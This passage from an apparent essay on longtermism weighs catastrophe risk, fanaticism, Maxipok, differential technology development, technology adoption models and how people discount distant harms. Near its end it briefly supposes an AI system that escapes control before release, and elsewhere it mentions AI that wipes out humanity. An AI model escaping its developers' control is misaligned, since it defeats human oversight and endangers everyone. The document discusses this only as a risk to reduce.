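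Cluelessness about long-term effects is not a reason to favour charities with short-term benefits. Greaves's main example is bednets. Saving children affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Foreign funding for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. On the restricted estimate of future lives, a change of 2.5 in a billion in the risk of extinction would matter as much as all the lives saved by $1 billion of bednets. Nobody can show that the indirect effects of bednets are smaller than that, or say whether they are good or bad. A donor who rejects AI safety work because its long-term effects are unclear would have to explain why the same doubt does not apply to bednets.

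### Is it safer to learn more and keep options open?

One reply to cluelessness is Greaves and MacAskill's suggestion that people who are unsure could fund research or save their money. More generally, people can avoid irreversible decisions and wait until they know more.

Suppose a government is considering a new technology that will bring either a gain of 10 units or a permanent loss of 20. It can launch the technology now, ban it for ever, or spend ten years and 1 unit to find out which. If q is the probability that the technology is good, launching now is worth 30q − 20 and waiting is worth 10q − 1. Waiting is the best choice for any q between 10 and 95 per cent, so people who disagree strongly about the technology can still agree to wait.

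That agreement depends on learning something while waiting. If ten years of research has only a 50 per cent chance of settling the question, waiting is best when q is between 20 and 90 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance, the range shrinks to 50 to 75 per cent, and with less than a 15 per cent chance, waiting is never best. The record of long-range forecasting is a reason not to expect too much from research on distant effects, although tests of the technology itself may settle a great deal.

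Research and delay can also have the mixed effects they are supposed to avoid. A study of how a pathogen could spread may help someone who wants to spread it. While a careful government waits, a less careful rival may launch the technology first. Waiting also leaves people exposed to any dangers the technology would have reduced. The argument for keeping options open is therefore most convincing when a mistake would be permanent, research is likely to reveal it, and other countries are waiting too. It is much less helpful in deciding whether the company should publish its training method, since secrecy has its own drawbacks and publication is irreversible.

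### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Even people who know the exact probabilities may not know what to do when those probabilities are extremely small. Suppose a government can pay for either a vaccine that is certain to save a billion lives or a project with one chance in 10³⁰ of allowing 10⁴⁵ people to live across the galaxy. The project's expected value is 10¹⁵ lives, a million times the vaccine's. Yet if ten billion people each took such a gamble every day for a million years, the chance that even one gamble succeeded would be about 4 in a trillion.

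*Fanaticism* is the view that a gamble with any probability of success above zero is better than any certain good, provided the prize is large enough. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, finds this counterintuitive but argues that rejecting it is worse. He starts by comparing one life saved for certain with a 99.9999 per cent chance of saving ten billion. Almost everyone would prefer the second. Lowering the probability slightly again while enormously increasing the number of lives seems to make the gamble better still. After about 69 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below 1 in 10³⁰. If each gamble is better than the one before it, the last must be better than saving one life for certain.

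Wilkinson admits that we could escape this argument by denying that every step is an improvement. At some point, no prize would then be large enough to make up for even a slightly lower chance of winning it. He thinks many people would accept that, so he gives further arguments about what it costs to reject fanaticism:

- We must either rank some gambles differently when every prize in them is multiplied by the same number, or let absurdly small differences in probability change our ranking.
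- Our choices today must sometimes depend on events that we cannot affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt.
- We must sometimes refuse to rank a gamble above a certain good even though we know we would do so if we learned more.

The Egyptian example is clearest if we avoid fanaticism by capping how much value can count. Each extra life then counts for less as the world's total value approaches the cap. So to decide whether to gamble on a vaccine, we might need to know how many happy people lived under the pharaohs, although neither choice would affect them. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that rejecting fanaticism in every case requires giving up at least one of three very plausible principles. One is that any outcome could be better or worse than it is.

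### Should we ignore very small probabilities?

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton defends the opposite view, that we should treat very small probabilities as zero however much is at stake. One of his examples is the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite, and someone who cared only about expected winnings would pay any price to play. But a player who paid $1 million would have about a 1 in 500,000 chance of getting the money back.

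The usual defence of maximising expected value is that it gives better results in the long run. As Wilkinson reports, Monton replies that each of us lives only once, and not for long enough to repeat very unlikely gambles until one succeeds. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force for a person's own interests, but thinks it has less in ethics, because a great many people make moral decisions, and fanatical choices will give better results if enough people make them. But if the chance of success is as low as 1 in 10³⁰, even humanity would need far more attempts than it could make in a million years. Wilkinson's reply therefore works only if there are vastly more decision makers elsewhere, and he says the universe plausibly contains infinitely many.

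Wilkinson also warns against trusting our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are good reasons not to ignore a 1 per cent risk, but they are much weaker evidence about how to treat a probability of 1 in 10³⁰, which is smaller by a factor of 10²⁸.

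Ignoring small probabilities causes practical problems too. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that the results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose we ignore any risk below one in a million. We then count a pandemic with a probability of 1 in 100,000, but if we list 100 equally likely strains separately, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million and we ignore them all. Barrington adds that someone who follows such a rule won't care how bad an ignored disaster would be or whether its probability becomes much smaller.

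Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues more modestly that our evidence is usually too coarse to give very unlikely outcomes a definite probability, so it is sometimes reasonable to round them down to zero. This argument does not require treating a known chance of 1 in 10³⁰ as worthless. It also fits how people produce such numbers. Tarsney, for example, got 1 in 50 trillion by dividing an assumed one percentage point among a thousand years of human labour, not from observed frequencies.

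### Are technological risks small in this sense?

For a society, the risk of a technological catastrophe is too large to count as a very small probability. Even Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure for an AI catastrophe is one in a thousand. A rule that ignored a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everyone would also imply that people shouldn't wear seat belts.

But a decision to spend money depends on how much the spending changes the risk, and that change can be tiny even when the risk is large. The table applies Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety and Tarsney's cautious figure for reducing existential risk to three budgets, assuming that each dollar does the same amount of good.

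| Budget | Chance of preventing a catastrophe, Greaves and MacAskill | Chance of making the difference, Tarsney |
|---|---|---|
| Government programme, $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 billion |
| Foundation grant, $1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 50 trillion |
| Single donor, $1,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 50,000 trillion |

On the first estimate, a society that refused to ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance would have good reason to pay for the programme. But if ten million donors had $1,000 each and treated any chance below one in a billion as zero, they would all refuse, even though together they could pay for the same programme. This is Barrington's problem again, except that the money is divided up instead of the disaster. Voters in large elections face a similar choice, and many think of their vote as a share in what the whole group does. A donor can reasonably think of a donation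 in the same way if enough others are contributing.

This reasoning also distinguishes AI safety from the galactic gamble, which would probably fail however many people paid for it. The AI safety donor's chance of making the difference is tiny mainly because $1,000 is a small part of a large effort. On Tarsney's figure, pooling the money helps much less, since even the $10 billion programme has only a 1 in 5 billion chance of making the difference. He finds that a $1 million grant to reduce existential risk is a borderline case under his own compromise, which allows people to ignore small probabilities in some situations.

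Coarse evidence is a more serious problem for a donor than a very small probability. If a safety project might also speed up dangerous development, a donor who estimates that a gift will lower the risk by 1 in 100 billion needs reason to think it won't raise the risk by the same amount. Joining with other donors increases both possible effects without showing which is more likely. Evidence about the particular project can help, such as whether rivals would use its results to build more powerful systems.

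## Is preventing extinction the best aim, or should technology be steered in other ways?

A donor with good evidence that a project lowers the risk of extinction could still ask whether another project would do more for the long-run future. One alternative is to speed up technological progress. If technology will eventually let far more people live good lives, each year of delay means that fewer of those lives are lived.

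### Survival or speed?

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many possible lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could support ten billion people. Each century of delay would then lose about 10²³ possible lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If computers can run conscious minds, the loss is far greater. A computer powered by one star might carry out 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds. Bostrom estimated this loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

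Bostrom concluded that safety matters much more than faster progress, even though these figures seem to make faster progress the most valuable aim. His reason was that extinction would lose the same lives for ever. If people could live among the stars for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of that time, which is as bad as a rise of one percentage point in the risk of never getting there. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he wrote that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. Even if people had only a billion years, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

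The case for ranking survival above speed holds only if the survivors have a very long future. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20 per cent a century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of only about five years. Greaves and Tarsney note that Bostrom gives little argument for the ranking, and that people will be able to reach fewer galaxies the later they set out, because the universe is expanding. This makes delay worse. But cutting the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would still outweigh a ten-year delay, unless the delay put more than one ten-thousandth of those galaxies out of reach. The ranking also assumes something like the total view, since people who count only those already alive have more reason to want speed.

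Bostrom turned his conclusion into a rule called *Maxipok*. Under this rule, anyone acting impartially for the good of everyone should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule treats all OK outcomes alike, including a dark age that ends after three centuries. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for setting the bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that worldwide mass suffering may not qualify.

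### A likelier future or a better one?

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, accepts that the far future matters most but rejects Maxipok. It divides the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, counting a catastrophe as zero. If an action changes P to P′ and K to K′, its value is

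(P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K)

The first term comes from making a good future more likely, and the second from making that future better. Maxipok is based only on the first.

Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and a future without catastrophe would score 50 on average, where 100 is the best that people could achieve. A safety programme would raise the chance to 82 per cent, and a programme to improve institutions would raise the average score to 55. The table shows the expected value of the future with neither programme, with each alone, and with both.

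| | Quality stays at 50 | Quality rises to 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival stays at 80% | 40 | 44 |
| Chance of survival rises to 82% | 41 | 45.1 |

If there is money for only one programme, following Maxipok would mean funding the safety programme, which adds 1 unit, instead of improving institutions, which adds 4. In this example, there is also more to gain from improving quality, since raising the score to 100 would add 40 units and removing all the risk would add 10. Someone who expects a surviving future to score 95 anyway should conclude that there is more to gain from reducing risk, since removing all of it would add 19 units and raising the score to 100 would add only 4.

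The paper argues that following Maxipok could even do harm. In its example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but lock in more authoritarian control, making civilization 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the government, even though humanity can expect 95 per cent of the future's value with it and 99 per cent without it.

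The example is a good objection to Maxipok only if the danger does not recur. If terrorists posed the same 1 per cent risk in every later century, humanity could expect only about 99 more centuries without the government. Under a government that kept people safe for a million years, the future would be worth 9,500 centuries at today's value, even after the 5 per cent loss.

### Are likely futures either excellent or worthless?

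Maxipok would be right if nobody could change K. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an assumption, *Dichotomy*, that would guarantee this. Under Dichotomy, possible futures fall into two clusters, one of very high value and the other close to zero, and nothing we do can move a future outside them. We could then change only the chance of ending up in the good cluster. Bostrom suggested a looser version when he wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

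One defence of Dichotomy is that any civilization that is good enough will keep improving, so a society that achieves 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to achieve 90 per cent. The paper replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of changing his mind. Great wealth could help, since people who have satisfied their own wants may spend the rest on moral aims. But those aims may be mistaken, and people might, for example, spend it all on temples to a favoured god.

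Dichotomy might also hold if value has a ceiling that most surviving civilizations would come close to. The paper describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free and happy lives on an unspoilt Earth. Few people would give this up for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction, so perhaps it is already close to the best possible. But suffering seems to have no matching limit, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. People could in principle reach about 10²² star systems. If one happy system is near the ceiling and misery adds up without limit, humanity's survival would be bad in expectation if there were more than about a 1 in 10²² chance that all those systems would become places of torment. Someone who accepted this reasoning might favour extinction, contrary to Maxipok.

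The paper gives more weight to the idea that the best use of resources is over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. If that is right, a future not devoted to that use would be nearly worthless by comparison. The evidence is thin and mixed, and the paper remains agnostic. In support of the idea, more than half of respondents in one survey said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Against it, perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way.

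Even if that idea is correct, different groups may divide space between them. If the people who make the best use of resources control 30 per cent of the stars, the future achieves about 30 per cent of its possible value, and raising their share to 31 per cent makes it better. Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy, the view that futures fall into two clusters. Someone who isn't sure whether futures cluster this way or spread out evenly should expect a mixture, with many futures in between. If the best futures would be enormously better in a world where Dichotomy is true, those cases would dominate the average. The paper rejects this argument because it would give the most weight to whichever theory implies the highest stakes, however unlikely that theory is.

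Maxipok might still be right if only existential catastrophes had lasting effects, but the paper considers a lock-in of values, institutions or power this century at least as likely as extinction. It adds that someone who thinks only the end of civilization has lasting effects should replace Maxipok with the narrower rule of maximising the chance that a civilization of human origin survives. That rule would give little reason to work on AI alignment, because AI systems that wiped out humanity could carry on such a civilization themselves.

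The paper recommends postponing lock-in or improving what gets locked in. Governments could postpone lock-in by agreeing to limit AI development or by temporarily banning claims to territory in space. They could improve the outcome by preventing any single country or company from controlling the most advanced AI, and by encouraging moral debate before any permanent decision. More generally, the paper recommends working on "grand challenges", in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. This broader aim still leaves out most multigenerational harms. If humanity lasts another million years, a dark age that destroyed everything of value for 300 years would reduce the value of the future by 0.03 per cent, which is below that threshold.

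### Replies to the case against Maxipok

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an online summary of the paper, objects that Bostrom called Maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, so a critic has to show that a different one would lead to better choices. The objection is fair because the paper lists other priorities but does not estimate what money spent on them would achieve, whereas Greaves and MacAskill tried to do this for AI safety.

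The same commenter defends a weaker form of Dichotomy, according to which most lock-ins that predictably make the future worse would leave it with less than a tenth of its value. These lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes, so anyone following Maxipok would already try to prevent them. If so, the two sides disagree only about moderate losses, such as the 5 per cent loss in the world-government example.

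Another commenter argues that dividing space among a vast number of groups would support Dichotomy, because their successes and failures would average out. If 10,000 groups each had an independent 50 per cent chance of building a good society, about half would almost certainly succeed. But people might still be able to change that average. Better laws on the treatment of digital minds, adopted before the groups separated, could improve every group's odds.

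Rivals can also agree more easily on survival. A third commenter notes that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should last. In a related objection, Greaves and Tarsney argue that enormous numbers of people have spent thousands of years trying to change human values and institutions in hundreds of competing directions, so a little more effort may achieve very little. Both objections apply more strongly to promoting particular values than to postponing lock-in. Rivals who fear that the other side's values might win could all have reason to want the delay.

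### How many decisions should the argument govern?

Greaves and Tarsney think that if reducing technological risks is the only good way to improve the far future, saying that those risks matter most would be more informative than talking about longtermism in general. Minimal longtermism covers choices about giving, careers and policy. *Beyond Existential Risk* would add decisions about constitutions, the legal status of digital minds and the ownership of space, and expansive longtermism would add nearly every other choice.

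Greaves and Tarsney describe a transport minister who cannot donate the transport budget to AI safety because colleagues or the courts would stop it. The minister's decisions may still affect the far future through the economy. Suppose a new railway adds $100 million to national income, and 0.001 per cent of that, or $1,000, goes towards reducing existential risk. If spending on risk reduction does 100 times as much good per dollar as ordinary spending, the $1,000 adds a thousandth of the railway's direct benefit, and the minister can ignore it. If it does ten billion times as much good, the $1,000 adds 100,000 times the direct benefit. Greaves and Tarsney consider it an open question which multiplier is closer to the truth.

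Even if the larger figure is right, the minister would not know which way to decide, because a richer economy may also develop dangerous technologies sooner. The argument gives much clearer guidance to officials who fund research, license dangerous technologies or design institutions that will be hard to change.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Officials can rarely stop a technology permanently, but they may be able to influence which technologies arrive first. In 2002 Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.

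Suppose cheap tools for making deadly viruses will arrive in 10 years, and a vaccine system that can stop any of those viruses will arrive in 20. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent in each year between, the total risk is about 10 per cent. Getting the vaccine system five years earlier would cut the total to about 5 per cent, and so would getting the tools five years later. Delaying both by five years would leave it at about 10 per cent. Doubling the speed of all research would also halve the gap, which fits Trammell and Aschenbrenner's point that growth can reduce danger. But it would leave only five years to prepare for the tools instead of ten.

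The order in which technologies arrive matters because people usually learn to handle new inventions by making mistakes. *Nick Bostrom*, an online introduction to his work, summarises his "vulnerable world hypothesis" as the idea that trial and error produces increasingly catastrophic risks as technology becomes more powerful. People are more likely to survive the next mistake if protection arrives first. Masks and air filters are of little use as weapons, so they are safer investments than systems for deflecting asteroids.

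When nobody knows which technologies will prove dangerous, governments can try to keep their choices reversible. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who believes transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep options open. They point to the "pacing problem", in which technology often advances faster than the law. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major treaties should require regular renewal. But this can also weaken good rules. If countries had to renew a ban on biological weapons every 20 years, with a 95 per cent chance of agreement each time, the ban would have only a 77 per cent chance of surviving five renewals.

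### Adopting a technology slowly while people learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how fast a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a disaster at some unknown time, which would damage every sector using it and leave some of them unable to switch back. The longer people go without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is coming.

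A planner should let a sector adopt the new technology once

gain this year > μ × λ × η × C

- μ is the current probability that there will be a disaster.
- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike, if there is going to be one.
- η is the probability that the sector could not switch back.
- C is the total cost, over all later years, of being stuck with the harmful technology.

In this model, irreversible harm is the only reason to delay adopting the new technology. If every sector could switch back at once, η would be zero, and society should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one.

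Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with rough figures for AI. They start with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also include lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so the chance of one falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 per cent after 40. When a disaster strikes, half the sectors using AI cannot switch back, and the yearly damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and the table applies their formula to two growth rates for the new technology.

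| | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors adopt it | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half of all sectors use it | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All sectors use it | Year 43 | Year 59 |

When a technology improves faster, adoption should start earlier but take much longer to finish. A more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in later years, so a short delay loses relatively little of it. This result applies only if the damage in a sector would exceed the new technology's output there. If the damage would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

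The model's planner discounts the future at 4 per cent a year, although growth offsets much of that, so the model does not require unusual concern for distant generations. Its weakest assumption is that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman reply that people can recognise many misuses before adoption becomes widespread. But in the slower case no sector uses the technology for 18 years, and it is hard to see why 18 years without a disaster should then reassure anyone. They accept that early use might teach people more, which could justify trials in a few sectors, but might also increase the danger.

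Private firms will adopt the technology too soon because they ignore part of the damage it could do to others. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. A tax could correct the timing. With the slower growth rate and the same figures, a firm that ignored possible damage equal to its yearly output would at first owe a tax of about 36 per cent of that output, falling to 15 per cent after 20 years. But a single tax rate for all sectors cannot correct the order. A government could instead let low-risk sectors choose freely and make the most dangerous ones wait until a fixed date, a policy that Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox.

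### What does delay cost?

Waiting also harms people. In *Regulating AI*, the economist Jason Furman writes that AI has enormous potential in health and education, and cites estimates that it will add 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth. An economy that waited 18 years would end up less than 2 per cent poorer than one that did not wait if the lowest estimate is right, and about 16 per cent poorer if the highest is right.

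Some of the losses from delay would be deaths. If medicines designed with AI would save 500,000 people a year, a ten-year delay would lead to five million deaths. On the total view, with a hundred trillion future lives at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by 5 in 100 million would make up for those deaths. Nobody could detect such a small change in risk, so people could use this reasoning to justify almost any delay. Before accepting deaths on that scale, a government should want evidence that people will use the extra time to make the technology safer.

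Delay could also let a less careful developer take the lead. Acemoglu and Lensman leave this out because their planner has no rivals. Suppose a careful company would have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it built a powerful AI system first, and a careless one would have a 10 per cent chance. If the careful company has an 80 per cent chance of finishing first, the overall risk is 3.6 per cent. Slowing down for more tests might halve the careful company's own risk to 1 per cent, but if this reduced its chance of finishing first to 60 per cent, the overall risk would rise to 4.6 per cent. If only the careful company slowed down, the overall risk would fall only if the careless company's chance of finishing first stayed below about 29 per cent. If both companies slowed equally and each halved its risk, the overall risk would fall to 1.8 per cent.

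A country can avoid some of this problem by restricting the use of a technology while research continues. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology keeps improving even when no sector uses it. Such a restriction could preserve the country's lead and still prevent harm from widespread use, but it would not protect against an AI system that escaped control before its developers released it.

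## Do decision makers discount distant harms, and does that defeat the argument?

Delaying a dangerous technology, or paying to make it safer, requires voters, officials and company executives to accept costs now. Critics often object that these people care little about anything that will happen after they have retired or died. This practical objection is different from the moral claim that later harms should count for less, and it takes three forms that people often run together:

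- The argument will not persuade people who discount the future.
- People's discounting shows what society prefers, and governments should respect that preference.
- Institutions cannot act on the argument, even if the people in them accept it.

Each can be true without the others. A minister might be persuaded and still lose the vote in parliament, and voters might want more spent on prevention than politicians assume.

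No fact about behaviour can show how bad a harm is. Someone who saves nothing for old age will need just as much money at 80 as someone who saved. But behaviour affects what a precaution will achieve. If a treaty would save a million lives and has a one in ten chance of being ratified by enough countries, its expected value is 100,000 lives. Behaviour is also evidence of what people want, which a democratic government has reason to take into account. And an institution has no duty to do something it really is unable to do.

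### How impatient are people?

In a typical experiment on discounting, people choose between a sum of money today and a larger sum later. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, combined the results of many such experiments and found signs of publication bias. By chance, some experiments should produce discount rates of zero or below, which make little sense, and others should produce rates that are far too high. Researchers tend to discard the very low results and keep the very high ones, which raises the average. The average published rate was 80 per cent a year, but only 33 per cent after correcting for this bias. At 33 per cent, $100 in a year is worth about $75 today.

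Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, contrast this with the rate of about 5 per cent in macroeconomic models, which have to fit interest rates and investment across whole economies. They suggest that individual preferences may not combine simply into a social preference.

If people discounted deaths at a constant 33 per cent a year, the death of all 8.3 billion people 81 years from now would matter less to them than one death today. The experiments give little reason to think anyone believes this. They measure how long people will wait for their own rewards, and someone may take the money today because the rent is due. Matousek and colleagues found that people are less patient about health than about money, but more patient when a choice is framed as one about losses. A technological catastrophe threatens people's health and is also a loss, so the first result suggests that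 people would discount it more and the second that they would discount it less.

Choices over short delays are also a poor guide to how people would treat long ones. Many people's discounting seems to be *hyperbolic*, meaning the yearly rate falls as the delay grows. In a simple version, a harm *k* years away has a weight of 1/(1 + 0.33*k*). The harm loses a quarter of its weight in the first year, as it would at a constant yearly rate of 33 per cent, but loses weight much more slowly after that. The table shows how many deaths today would count as much as a million deaths later.

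| Pattern of discounting | In 10 years | In 50 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 33% | 58,000 | Less than 1 | Almost none |
| Hyperbolic, starting at 33% | 233,000 | 57,000 | 29,000 |
| Constant 5% | 614,000 | 87,000 | 7,600 |

Two people who make the same choices about next year could therefore differ by a factor of about 70 billion in the weight they give to a harm in the next century.

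*Present bias* is a single reduction in the weight people give to everything that is not immediate, on top of any yearly discount rate. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, estimate this reduction at about 6 per cent for money and 25 per cent for other rewards. It does not grow with time, so present bias alone would leave a catastrophe in a thousand years with about three-quarters of its weight. It can still lead people to postpone a costly precaution every year, even if they care about the result. But they may agree today to start paying next year, because the bias then reduces the weight of the cost as well as the benefit.

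### Other reasons for doing nothing

A person may do nothing about a distant danger for reasons other than impatience. The table lists three. One is *scope neglect*, the tendency to react to a disaster in much the same way regardless of how many victims it would have.

| Reason for doing nothing | What the person might think | What could change their behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | It will happen too late to matter much | Evidence that it will happen soon |
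| Disbelief | It won't happen, or nothing can prevent it | Evidence about the danger or the remedy |
| Scope neglect | It would be terrible, like other disasters | Attention to how much is at stake |
| Leaving the cost to others | Somebody else should pay | Assurance that others will pay their share |

Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and would bring each of ten countries $1 billion in benefits. Even if none of them discounts the future, no country gains by paying for it alone, although together they would gain $8 billion after costs. An observer who saw all ten do nothing might wrongly conclude that they did not care about later generations.

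In the public debate about AI, doubt that the harm will happen seems to matter more than discounting of distant harms. Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, so their opposite views of the danger do not come from one caring more about extinction than the other.

### Do voters reward preparation?

Some of the best evidence about political incentives comes from natural disasters, because governments can spend money before a disaster or after it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether the president's party did better in counties where the federal government had spent more in the previous three years. They followed about 3,100 counties through the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and allowed for national swings.

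Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect. An estimated $27,000 of relief won one extra vote, while each dollar of preparedness prevented an estimated $15 of damage. Spending the same $27,000 on preparedness would have prevented about $400,000 of damage, with no detectable gain in votes. The $15 is an average for past projects, so the next project might prevent less.

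Government spending shifted from preparedness toward relief, which voters rewarded. In the three years before the 1988 election, the federal government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent 5 cents, or 1 cent excluding firefighting grants that were mostly a response to terrorism.

Healy and Malhotra's tests suggest that shortsightedness does not explain how these voters behaved, even though the paper's title calls them myopic. If voters were simply shortsighted, relief in the final year before an election should have had a larger effect than relief over three years, but the effects were similar. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than longer ones. Who received the money did matter. Voters rewarded direct payments to individuals, such as compensation for farmers who had lost their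 crops, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Impatience cannot explain this difference, because clearing debris helps people just as soon as a cheque does.

Preparedness spending mostly pays for things people share, so the study contains little evidence about preparedness payments to individuals. Its estimate for such payments is too imprecise to rule out that voters would reward them as much as relief. Grants to strengthen people's own houses against storms, for example, might win votes even if flood barriers do not.

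Later research also suggests that voters are not simply opposed to preparation. According to *Preparation versus relief* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2021), Bechtel and Mannino traced opposition to preparedness spending to missing information or misconceptions about its advantages over relief. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on a 2022 study, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief, and that voters are more interested in preparedness than researchers had understood. These findings are compatible with the election results, since people may favour flood barriers when asked and still vote on other issues.

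The election results support a weak version of the claim that institutions cannot act. Politicians gained nothing measurable from preparedness, and spending on it was low. But the federal government still spent an average of $195 million a year on it between 1985 and 2004, which prevented a great deal of damage. Precautions are still possible under weak incentives, but they are rarer and smaller than they should be, which is a reason to change the incentives.

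### How do people judge extinction?

Floods happen often enough for voters to learn from them, but nobody has experienced human extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about how most people would compare his three outcomes. They replaced his wars with an unspecified catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people or everyone. Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, as Parfit expected. The researchers then asked those participants whether the greater difference was between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 per cent dying and everyone dying. People who chose the second answer found extinction "uniquely bad".

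Different groups read different versions of the question. The table shows the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | British participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
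| It kills people, and survivors' descendants would have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

As Parfit expected, few people found extinction uniquely bad without a prompt. Schubert and colleagues think most participants were focusing on the immediate deaths, which would explain why the answers changed when the victims were zebras or when nobody died. (The smaller change among Americans in the version about infertility could have been due to chance.)

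The last two rows are evidence against steep discounting. Someone who discounted at 33 per cent a year would place almost no value on the distant future, however good it was, so hearing about it should not change their answer. Many participants gave a different answer, which suggests that they had not been thinking about the long term. But the prompts were not subtle, and some people may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. Half of the British participants who read the reminder still did not find extinction uniquely bad. Some of them may not consider it a loss if future people never exist.

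People can judge that extinction would be terrible without wanting to spend money on preventing it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the United States and China. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 per cent among Americans and 15 per cent among Chinese participants. But when asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, the median answers were 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. Another group of Americans ranked extinction sixth of eight issues, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

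Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in two experiments with Americans:

- They first asked some participants how likely a disaster that killed a city of one million people would have to be to become the top priority. This made the scale of extinction more obvious, and the median probability that participants required for extinction fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent. When participants chose between reducing extinction risk and spending on issues such as healthcare, however, their priorities did not change significantly.
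- They gave other participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, including examples in which an unlikely disaster deserved attention because so many people could die. Most learned the method, but their priorities stayed the same. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among people who had no training.

These results support the claim that the argument will fail to persuade many people, at least in a short lesson, but they do not show that impatience is the reason. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, or that people may put present suffering first. Participants also thought governments could do much more than ordinary citizens to reduce the risk. That belief is probably true, but it also makes it easy to leave the problem to somebody else.

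An argument can be correct even if it persuades few people. Failing to persuade is mainly a problem for campaigners, who may do better with proposals that also bring visible benefits soon.

### Should governments follow people's preferences?

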